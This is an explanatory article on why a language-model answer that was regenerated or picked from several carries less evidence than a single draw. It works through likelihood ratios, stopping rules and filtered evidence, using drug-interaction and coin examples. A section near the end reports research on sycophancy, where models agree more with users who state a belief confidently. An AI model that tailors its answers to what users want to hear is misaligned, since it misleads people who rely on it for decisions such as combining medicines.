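# How regeneration and best-of-n selection weaken what a model's answer shows

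## How model answers are drawn and what one answer can show

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give different answers to the same question, so an answer that someone shares may have been picked from several. Regeneration, or resampling, means generating another answer to the same prompt. Best-of-*n* selection means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that a person or a program rates highest. Either practice can give the user a better answer, but a reader who sees only the chosen answer and doesn't know about the discarded ones will often take it for stronger evidence than it is. How far the reader overestimates it depends on how likely the model was to give that answer on a single try, and therefore on how the model produces answers.

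### Drawing an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 such draws, and the finished answer is one *sample* from everything the model might have written.

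Temperature is a number, $T$, that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to about 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 51% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the top-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

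Small differences early in a reply can grow. If the first word happens to be "No", the model generates every later token with that "No" as context, and the rest of the reply will usually give reasons for it.

Developers can no longer choose the temperature on many current models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic removed with Claude Opus 4.7. The software company Braintrust says developers can set the temperature on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later models only after turning reasoning off.

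### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, although in theory it should give the same text every time. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Two identical requests can be computed differently because a server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) both explain this batching. Busier servers run larger batches, and users can see neither the load nor the batch size. The Thinking Machines article rejects another popular explanation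 as the main cause, namely that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time. Its test repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and the results matched to the last bit.

The resulting differences are tiny. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, because then, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes, a change in the last bit can flip which one wins, and the two texts part ways from there. Thinking Machines sent a model one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. After its engineers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 came out identical, at some cost in speed. On commercial services the effect varies by model. In the tests of *Quantifying non deterministic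 drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced different outputs about a quarter of the time with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with Meta's small Llama 3.1. (Different wording need not mean a different answer, of course.)

Even when temperature zero works perfectly, the output doesn't show whether a token beat its rival by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

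### The answer rate

The *answer rate* is the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. An outsider can learn it only by asking many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting how often that answer appears. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, used 30 independent repeats per question. When they asked GPT-4o for a random digit, it returned 7 about 70% of the time. Thirty repeats still give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the true rate is 70%.

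Asking again in the same chat draws from a different distribution than asking in a fresh conversation, because the earlier turns become part of the prompt. When Vo and colleagues repeated the request inside one long conversation, so that the input included the model's earlier digits, each digit came up roughly 10% of the time.

How often a model gives an answer doesn't measure how likely that answer is to be true. If a model asked for a random digit answers 7 in 70% of samples, 7 is not 70% likely to be correct, because the question has no correct digit. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, found a similar skew when they asked ChatGPT for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

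### How much answers vary

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. All ten answers agreed for 80.2% of the hypotheses with GPT-3.5 and 86.8% with GPT-5 mini.

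GPT-5 mini got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times and another 13.9% wrong all ten times. Its answers were consistent in both groups, but the lower figure in SciTechDaily, which reported consistent results in only about 73% of cases, covers just the first. For the remaining hypotheses, a second try could change the verdict. Cicek says in Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, that several of them split five to five.

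Open-ended questions look far less stable. SparkToro, a marketing research company, and the start-up Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers give ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 prompts asking for brand or product recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in November and December 2025. Two runs of the same prompt produced the same list less than once in 100 times, and the same list in the same order about once in 1,000, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Yet some individual names appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers. The answer rate therefore depends on what counts as "the same answer". A whole list can have a rate near zero while one name on it has a rate of 80%.

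In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) ran 200 prompts 50 times each on ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini and Perplexity for each of two countries, collecting 60,000 answers between 11 and 14 July 2026. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time, and two lists shared on average 60% of their combined items. Stability varied mostly by prompt; topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5% of the variation. Prompts with an objective answer were steadier than prompts that asked for an opinion. The researchers measured the public websites as a whole, so web search and the companies' own experiments may have contributed to the differences along with the random draw.

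The newest models can be very consistent on simple, closed choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed payment and an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing, repeating each version 50 times to find the payment at which the choice switched. Across repeats, the standard deviation of this switching point was 0.002 game tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, which must be a mistake, since its standard deviation is the largest.) In tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the variation mostly shrank with each generation.

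Averages like these don't reliably predict how stable the verdict is on any one question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly judged which of two texts was better, and the verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average. But on many of the 29 questions it never flipped, and on some the split was close to even. A reader who has only one answer usually can't tell which kind of question it came from.

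### The weight of one answer

The standard measure of how much an observation should move somebody is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says what to do with it:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

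Suppose someone asks a model whether two drugs interact and takes its first answer, which is "yes". Suppose the model answers "yes" to such questions 80% of the time when the drugs interact and 20% of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the answer multiplies the odds of an interaction by 4, whereas a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. If the person had thought an interaction had a 25% chance, the odds were 1 to 3 and are now 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

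The business hypotheses show how far this can depart from a model's accuracy. GPT-5 mini was right about 80% of the time overall, but Cicek and colleagues found that it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the published research had failed to support. It called the other 83.6% true. Even if it had also called every supported hypothesis true, the likelihood ratio of a single "true" would be only 1/0.836, or about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability to about 55%. Overall accuracy was high because most of the hypotheses were supported. At least 76% must have been for the model to reach 80% accuracy, so a program that always printed "true" would have scored at least 76%. Published findings served as the answer key, and some of those may themselves be wrong.

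A likelihood ratio of this sort combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is random variation between draws, and the other is whether the question is one the model gets wrong every time, like the 13.9% above. On those questions a new draw repeats the same mistake, so agreement among several draws is a weaker sign of truth than it first appears.

### Two things an answer can be evidence for

So far the claims have been about the world, such as that the drugs interact or that the hypothesis holds. The same answer can also be evidence about the model, either that it tends to answer this way or that it is able to. Each of these claims has its own likelihood ratio. For example, we can learn a good deal about GPT-4o from its answer of 7, but nothing about the world.

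When the claim is about a tendency, the probabilities in the ratio are answer rates. If one person believes that a model gives some alarming reply 90% of the time and another believes 1%, a single unselected draw that contains the reply favours the first belief by 90 to 1. The same draw favours a rate of 90% over a rate of 60% by only 1.5 to 1, so distinguishing closer rates takes many draws. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the most frequent first item when it led by 40 percentage points or more, but only about half the time when it led by 10 or fewer.

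Showing that a model can do something takes less evidence. One correct answer is enough if luck is an unlikely explanation. A coin flip would answer a true-or-false question correctly half the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the model must read a neon sign in a picture and list the colour of the third letter of each word. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a correct answer there, because the answer is a sequence of five colours.

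That benchmark, from Google, measures both ability and reliability. The researchers asked 18 recent models 544 elementary questions, drew six answers per question from each model at the provider's default sampling settings, and used those six to estimate the results for four answers.

| Model | Right on one draw | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
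| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra the three columns hardly differ, so on these questions one answer is a fair guide to the next. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets about 84% of the questions right at least once in four tries, but only 53% right every time. A correct answer from it shows that it can do the task, but not whether it will succeed again. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of a panel of models had answered wrongly, so everyday questions of similar difficulty would probably show smaller gaps.

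This arithmetic assumes that nobody chose the answer, but several people or programs might have. A user can press the regenerate button until they get a reply they like. A developer can pick which outputs go into a demonstration or a paper. A *scaffold*, the program around a model that gives it tools and runs it repeatedly, can discard failed attempts before any person sees them. The provider, the company that runs the model, can generate several answers on its own servers and send back one. An evaluator, who tests models and publishes the results, can report the best of several runs. More than one of them may have acted on the same answer, each with its own *selection rule* for what to keep, and a reader can't tell this from the text. The reader has then observed that such an answer was kept, which can be far more probable than the model producing it on a single try, so the likelihood ratio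 changes.

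## How choosing among answers changes what the chosen one proves

Suppose a user wants to show that two drugs interact. They ask a model up to *n* times, stopping if it answers "yes", and show only that answer. To weigh the "yes" as evidence, a reader needs the probability that this user would get one within *n* tries if the drugs interact, and the probability if they don't.

### The likelihood ratio after n tries

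Let $p_1$ be the answer rate of "yes" when the claim is true and $p_0$ the rate when it is false, with $p_1$ the larger. Assume for now that the draws are independent. One draw fails to give a "yes" with probability $1-p$, and *n* draws in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The user therefore gets at least one "yes" with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-(1-p_1)^n}{1-(1-p_0)^n}$$

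With one try, the ratio is $p_1/p_0$. As *n* grows, its numerator and denominator both approach 1, and so does the ratio, because a user who keeps trying will eventually get a "yes" whether or not the claim is true. The table shows the results for a model that answers "yes" to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and for a reader who starts from even odds.

| Tries allowed | Chance of a "yes" if true | Chance of a "yes" if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after seeing the "yes" |
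|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 1.78 | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 1.48 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

A reader who thinks the "yes" came from a single draw will give the claim a 70% probability. If the user was prepared to try ten times, the probability should be 51%. This is true whether the user stops at the first "yes" or generates all ten answers at once and picks a "yes", because the reader learns only that at least one of ten draws would have come out "yes".

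Selection moves some of the evidence into the cases where the user never gets the answer they wanted. If the reader knows that somebody tried five times and never got a "yes", the likelihood ratio is $(0.3/0.7)^5$, or about 0.014, and the probability of the claim drops from 50% to 1.4%. But a user who fails will usually show nothing, so readers mostly see the successes, which are weaker evidence.

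How fast the ratio falls depends mainly on $p_0$. Once *n* is large, the ratio is roughly $1+(1-p_0)^n$. An answer that the model rarely gives can still be good evidence after a lot of selection. Suppose a model produces a detailed explanation for 1% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 10 for a single draw, 9.6 for ten tries, 6.7 for a hundred and 1.6 for a thousand. If the model could never produce the answer for a false claim, $p_0$ would be zero and no number of tries would weaken the evidence. A good automatic checker is meant to bring $p_0$ close to zero.

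The same formula applies to claims about the model. An alarming reply that favors a claim by 90 to 1 as a single unselected draw favors it by only about 10 to 1 if the person showing it was willing to try ten times, and by 1.6 to 1 if they were willing to try a hundred times. Such a screenshot still shows that the model can give the reply.

Independence between tries is a strong assumption, because models' answers are partly fixed, as GPT-5 mini's were on most of the business hypotheses. In the extreme case, a model never changes its answer to a given question but answers "yes" to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio then stays at 2.33 however many times the user asks. If half the questions are fixed in this way and the other half behave as in the table, repeated asking lowers the ratio towards a floor of 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. In general, the floor is the share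 of true claims for which repeated asking can produce a "yes", divided by the same share for false claims. The formula therefore overstates how much retrying weakens the evidence when answers are partly fixed. However, rewording the question between tries may change an otherwise fixed answer.

### What a full record shows

Now suppose the user reports every answer: four noes followed by a "yes". The probability of that sequence is $0.3^4 \times 0.7$ if the claim is true and $0.7^4 \times 0.3$ if it is false. The ratio is about 0.08, which lowers a reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 7%. If the user had made up to five tries and shown only the "yes", that probability would have risen to 55%.

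Each "no" before the "yes" multiplies the ratio by 3/7. A "yes" on the first try gives a ratio of 2.33, on the second 1, on the third 0.43, and on the fourth 0.18. A reader who knows only that the "yes" came within five tries has to average over these possibilities. The favourable ones are more common, so the result is slightly above 1, but some readers will see a "yes" that came on the third try or later and should have lowered their confidence.

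The 0.08 doesn't depend on why the user stopped after five answers. One user might have planned five draws from the start, and another might have planned to continue until the first "yes". Both could end up with this record, and for both its probability is $(1-p)^4\,p$. A *stopping rule*, the rule for when to stop generating answers, doesn't affect the ratio if it depends only on answers the reader can see. It contributes the same factor whether the claim is true or false, so that factor cancels.

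Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. According to *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), George Barnard was probably the first to state it, in the late 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who thought the idea "patently wrong" when he heard it from Barnard in 1952 but later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted something "so patently right".

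### Why frequentists object

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would mislead people over many repetitions, and that depends on the stopping rule. To test the hypothesis that the drugs interact against the record of four noes and a "yes", they calculate how often a record at least this unfavourable would occur if the drugs did interact. If the plan was to draw five answers, that means at most one "yes" in five, which has a probability of 3.1%. If the plan was to continue until the first "yes", it means at least four noes at the start, which has a probability of 0.8%. The *p*-values differ even though the answers are identical, because the two plans allow different sets of other possible records. The Bayesian's ratio is 0.08 under both plans.

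Frequentists worry mainly about researchers who keep testing until they get a result they like. A researcher who gets a *p*-value of 0.08, adds subjects and tests again has more than a 5% chance of a false positive, even if the final report shows a *p*-value just under 0.05. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, gives the real error rate as the probability of getting a "significant" result at any of the looks at the data up to the stopping point. Frequentists do run trials with repeated looks, but they adjust for the number. Bayesians often object that a stopping rule is only an intention in the researcher's head and so can't affect the evidence. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo replies that the rule changes how well the test can tell a true hypothesis from a false one.

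*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) agrees that optional stopping is cheating when the researcher reports *p*-values. It adds that a researcher who reports a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for whole hypotheses, can't mislead anyone this way, even by keeping the stopping rule secret.

The 70/30 model shows why Bayesians don't need to know the stopping rule, provided they see every answer. Suppose a user publishes every answer and stops as soon as the yeses outnumber the noes by three. A record with that lead has a likelihood ratio of $(7/3)^3$, or 12.7. If the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching the lead is $(3/7)^3$, about 8%, however many answers the user is willing to generate, because noes tend to accumulate faster than yeses. A user who shows only the first "yes" and hides the noes before it succeeds with a false claim 97% of the time within ten tries.

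Something similar holds for picking out an answer to quote. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox that the statistician Philip Dawid raised in 1994: a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about a quantity whether the analyst chose it in advance or because it stood out in the data, since the Bayesian has already taken all the data into account. Likewise, a reader who can see all ten answers loses no information when someone highlights one of them.

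Bayesians themselves attach some conditions. As *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out, a stopping rule can itself be informative. If a user stops asking because they have looked the interaction up in a pharmacology handbook, the fact that they stopped provides information that the answers don't. The rule also matters to anyone choosing a procedure before there are any results. Andrew Backe, a philosopher of science, argues that people then have to ask how well the planned experiment is likely to distinguish between the hypotheses, and that some plans with optional stopping fail by both Bayesian and frequentist standards. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) similarly argues that rules that don't change a Bayesian's probabilities can still affect what the Bayesian should do.

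This dispute matters little for a single "yes" from an unknown number of tries. The Bayesian gives it a likelihood ratio near 1, and the frequentist says the procedure would have produced a "yes" anyway.

### When the reader doesn't know n

Usually nobody tells the reader the number of tries, *n*. The reader then has to assign probabilities to the possible values of *n* and use them to average the formula's numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

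Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the user asked once or was prepared to ask ten times. With the 70/30 model, the user has an 85% chance of having a "yes" to show if the claim is true (halfway between 70% and nearly 100%) and about a 64% chance if it is false, a ratio of 1.34. Averaging the table's two ratios, 2.33 and 1.03, gives 1.68, which is too high because persistent users are more likely than one-try users to have a "yes" to show and so deserve more weight. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, seeing the "yes" raises the probability that this user was prepared to ask ten times from 50% to about 66%.

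A small suspicion does less damage. If the reader gives only a 10% chance to the ten-try story, the ratio is about 2.0. Readers can disagree a lot about how far to trust a screenshot while agreeing entirely about the model, simply because they have different ideas of the person who posted it. (Whether people make any such correction in practice is a separate question, taken up with users who ask again.)

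### Filtered evidence

The same reasoning applies to any evidence that somebody has picked out before passing it on. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a "clever arguer". One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires someone to persuade a buyer that the diamond is in B. The arguer may say only true things but can leave others out. They mention that box B has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty boxes.

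The stamp is real evidence, and so is each other sign the arguer mentions. But with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could build a case for either box, so the buyer seems to have no way to decide. Yudkowsky's solution is to count the arguer's choice as part of the evidence. The buyer has observed that an arguer with this employer, choosing from everything they knew, decided to mention the stamp, so the likelihood ratio has to be for that event.

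Zack M. Davis works through a numerical version, also from Yudkowsky, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which brings them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 6%.

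A user with a regenerate button more often resembles a third reporter, who picks any three heads to show and does not mention the other flips. The listener then learns only that there were at least three heads in ten flips. This has a probability of 99.7% with the heads-favouring coin and 70% with the other, so the ratio is 1.42 and the probability that the coin favours heads is 59%. The same true statement about three flips can therefore justify a belief of 89%, 59% or 6% that the coin favours heads, depending on how the reporter chose the flips.

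Davis argues that listeners are never systematically misled if they know a reporter's selection rule, but can be badly misled if they are mistaken about it. He imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will include about a hundred tails, and a reporter whom everyone trusts could read out only those hundred and convince people that the coin nearly always lands tails. Similarly, if a model gives some strange answer in 1% of samples, ten thousand samples would include about a hundred genuine transcripts of it.

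Selected evidence is still worth something. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing it entirely, because people could then use "that argument was filtered" to reject any argument they disliked. In a short blog post, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that building a convincing argument takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources won't manage it. A convincing argument is therefore somewhat more likely to exist when the claim is true, which makes it evidence for the claim.

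The formula supports this, since the ratio is above 1 for every finite *n*. But how far above 1 depends on how hard it is to get support for a false claim from the model, and dkl9's argument relies on this being hard. If the claim is false, getting a bare "yes" from the 70/30 model usually takes only three or four seconds of clicking, while getting a long derivation in which every step holds up may be close to impossible. So a sceptical reader should look for parts of the answer that would have been hard to get from the model if the claim were false.

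### When the best of many is better evidence than one at random

Selection doesn't always weaken the chosen answer as evidence, though it has in every case so far. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that when results fall on a graded scale, the highest results from a larger batch can be either more or less informative to a decision-maker than the same number of random ones.

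In the simplest case, a score is the true quantity plus noise, $x = \theta + \varepsilon$. Someone draws *k* scores and shows the highest to a reader who knows *k*. Choosing the highest raises the score, but the reader knows roughly by how much and can subtract the increase. It also changes how much the noise varies from one occasion to the next, which the reader can't subtract. If the highest of *k* noise terms varies less than a single one, the chosen score is a more precise measurement than a single score would be.

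With normal (bell-curve) noise, the highest of ten scores varies less than a single score. The upper tail of the curve thins out faster and faster, so the highest score rarely lands far above its typical value. If one draw has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59.

Exponential noise has a sharp floor, with most values just above it and a long upper tail. A random score often lands near the floor, so it gives a fairly close estimate of $\theta$. The highest of ten scores nearly always comes from the tail, where scores are more spread out, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. It is $F(\varepsilon)=\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, where $F$ is the probability that the noise is at most $\varepsilon$. Raising $F$ to the power *k* gives the distribution of the highest of *k* draws, which for the Gumbel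 is the original curve shifted up by $\log k$. After subtracting $\log k$, the reader can learn as much about $\theta$ from the highest score as from a random one.

Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, when one score is reported, more selection always helps the reader if the logarithm of $-\log F$ is concave (bends downwards) and always hurts if it is convex (bends upwards). This function is a straight line only for the Gumbel distribution.

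The table shows the size of the effect for a reader who must decide whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, starting from even odds. It gives the share of wrong decisions when the reader uses the best possible cutoff and, in the last column, when the reader mistakes the best of ten for a random score.

| Noise | One random score | Best of ten, reader knows | Best of ten, reader thinks it is random |
|---|---|---|---|
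| Normal | 31% | 19% | 49% |
| Gumbel | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Exponential | 18% | 31% | 49% |

With normal noise, the benefit is substantial and keeps growing with *k*. Di Tillio and colleagues show that as *k* increases without limit, a reader who knows *k* learns $\theta$ exactly, but slowly, and the standard deviation is still about 0.35 at a thousand draws. This result depends on the reader knowing both *k* and the shape of the noise, especially how thin its upper tail is. Someone reading a model's best score out of several runs will rarely know the tail that well, and the last column shows that a reader who doesn't realize there was any selection would do about as well by guessing at random.

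Not knowing whether a score was selected does not always do this much harm. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues find that an unsuspected choice between two scores leaves the error rate unchanged if the noise is symmetric and the reader starts out undecided. The reader wrongly accepts more bad cases but correctly accepts just as many more good ones. They also find that a reader who can't tell whether *k* is 1 or 2 does worse than one who knows, but with normal noise often still does better than with a random score.

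### Why a yes-or-no answer doesn't benefit

The best of ten graded scores still tends to be higher when $\theta$ is higher, so it remains informative. A yes-or-no answer becomes less informative under selection because "yes" is the highest possible score, and with enough tries the best answer will almost always be "yes" whether the claim is true or false. For a reader who starts at even odds and knows *n*, a single answer from the 70/30 model leads to the wrong decision 30% of the time. The error rate rises to 34% with the best of three, 42% with the best of five, and 49% with the best of ten.

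Selection can still help some readers. When *n* is known, a report that all the answers were noes is rare but very strong evidence, which is valuable to a reader who would otherwise have accepted the claim. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a similarly coarse scale, in which a researcher privately runs two experiments, each with a result of 0, 1 or 2, and reports the better one. When every underlying chance is one-half, the top result is reported 44% of the time instead of 25%, and an evaluator who sees it expects an average treatment effect of 0.71 instead of 0.75. After the bottom result, the expected effect is 0 instead of 0.25. An evaluator with a low bar for acceptance can benefit from this stronger bad news. But an evaluator who requires an expected effect of at least 0.72, for example, loses, because no result is now good enough.

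When users don't disclose *n*, the number of answers they generated, readers can't learn from the failed attempts either. A user who got ten noes posts nothing or tries an eleventh time without saying so, and readers can't distinguish that user from someone who never asked.

Hiding the number of tries does less damage when scores are graded. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025, in progress) models a sender who pays a small fixed cost per draw and shows only the highest score to a receiver who can't see the number of draws. If the sender doesn't know the truth either, there is always an equilibrium in which the score remains partly informative, because the receiver can work out how many draws were worth paying for and discount the score accordingly. The sender gains nothing on average, since the receiver's beliefs must average out to what they were at the start.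 But the sender still has to pay for the draws, because the receiver assumes they were made.

A sender who knows the truth may draw more answers when it is unfavourable, to reach a score that would have taken fewer draws if the truth were favourable. Suppose that users with a true claim ask the 70/30 model once, while users with a false claim ask up to ten times, stopping at the first "yes". By the yes-or-no formula, the chance of getting a "yes" is then 70% for true claims and 97% for false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.72, so a reader who starts at 50% should lower their belief in the claim to 42% after seeing the "yes".

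## Users who ask again until they like the answer

Most people who press a chatbot's regenerate button aren't trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a man takes two medicines and asks a model whether they are safe to combine, hoping for a "yes". Each time it answers "no", he thinks it may have made a mistake and presses the button. He stops at the first "yes", and that is the answer he remembers and passes on to his wife.

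The man suspects a mistake only when the answer is "no", so he never checks a mistaken "yes". Each step still looks sensible, because models do make mistakes and the second answer could well be better than the first.

### Why asking twice is not the problem

The table compares four users of the same model as before, which says "yes" to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, with each answer drawn independently. All four users hope for a "yes" and ask at most twice.

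| The user's rule | Ends with "yes" if the claim is true | Ends with "yes" if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of that "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Always ask twice and keep the second answer | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Always ask twice and accept "yes" only if both answers are "yes" | 49% | 9% | 5.44 |
| Ask again only after a "no" and keep the last answer | 91% | 51% | 1.78 |

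A user who always asks twice and keeps the second answer still gets an ordinary single draw. The ratio falls only if the user asks again because the answer was unwelcome, and it falls even if they do this only some of the time. For example, a user who retries half of their "no" answers, once each, ends up with a ratio of about 2.0.

A "yes" is stronger evidence when the user does the opposite, asking again only after a *welcome* answer and believing it only if it comes up a second time. This gives the same 5.44 as demanding two yeses. It is a good rule for someone about to combine two medicines, although it makes a final "no" less informative.

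The harm occurs only if the man also forgets the first answer. If he gets a "no" and then a "yes" and counts both, they cancel out, and he is as unsure as he was before he asked.

Two people who want opposite answers can both get support from the same model. Suppose the model judges a claim correctly 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and each attempt is independent. If one person wants a "yes", the other wants a "no", and each is willing to ask five times, the chance that both get the answer they want is about 83%, whether the claim is true or false.

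### Rewording, pushing back and switching models

The regenerate button draws from the same distribution each time because the prompt doesn't change. Other ways of asking again change how likely each answer is. Rewording the question gives the model a new prompt. Pushing back ("Are you sure?") keeps the earlier exchange in the prompt and adds an objection. Switching to another company's model means drawing from a different distribution.

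This matters most when the model gives the same answer almost every time, as GPT-5 mini did on most of the business hypotheses. Regenerating would rarely change such an answer, but rewording the question or switching models might.

Rewording can improve a question. If the man adds the doses he takes, the model has something relevant to work with, and the new answer deserves more weight than the old one. Rewording becomes a problem when it mainly tells the model what he would like to hear, because models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, to study what provokes sycophancy. Models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user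 expressed, and it was stronger when the prompt stated the belief in the first person ("I believe...") than when it attributed the belief to "the user".

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found a similar result with a different method. In *SWAY*, they worded the same content to lean towards a claim or against it, and measured how far a model's agreement moved between the two versions. Across six models, agreement moved further when the wording expressed stronger commitment.

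A frustrated user's wording probably drifts in this direction, from "Are these safe to combine?" to "I'm quite sure these are safe to combine." Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the confident wording raises the chance of a "yes" from 70% to 90% when the claim is true and from 30% to 60% when it is false. A user who asks the neutral question first, and tries the confident wording only after a "no", ends up with a "yes" for 97% of true claims and 72% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of that "yes" is 1.35, compared with 1.78 if the user repeats the neutral question after a "no" instead.

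*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy mathematically as a form of selection, in which the AI gives the user examples that fit the user's hypothesis when it should draw them from the world as it is. A rational user who mistakes these for unselected examples is likely to become increasingly confident in a wrong hypothesis, even if every example is true. A user who asks leading questions and also regenerates unwelcome replies is filtering evidence that the model has already filtered.

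Users can undo some of this. Dubois and colleagues found that turning statements into questions before the model answered them reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling the model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. They got better results by having the model consider what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. The man with the medicines could do something similar by asking in one fresh chat why the combination is safe and in another why it is dangerous. If the model agrees with him both times, its agreement is very weak evidence for either claim.

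Users can switch models to check an answer or to look for one they like better. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found people comparing platforms and looking for inconsistencies to catch a chatbot flattering them. That is a sound use of a second model. The comparison no longer works as a check if users try the second model only after disliking the first one's answer, and then believe whichever model agrees with them.

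### What logs show about repeat requests

The most detailed figures on asking again come from programmers. For *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (2025), Nam, Omran and colleagues analysed four weeks of logs from January and February 2025 for a tool in Google's code editor. A developer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and then accepts the suggested edit, discards it or presses a retry button. Of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous prompt word for word within ten minutes and at nearly the same place in the code. In rare cases, a developer sent the identical prompt up to 13 times. In a separate count of about 108,000 pairs of successive prompts, the two prompts were identical in 20% of cases.

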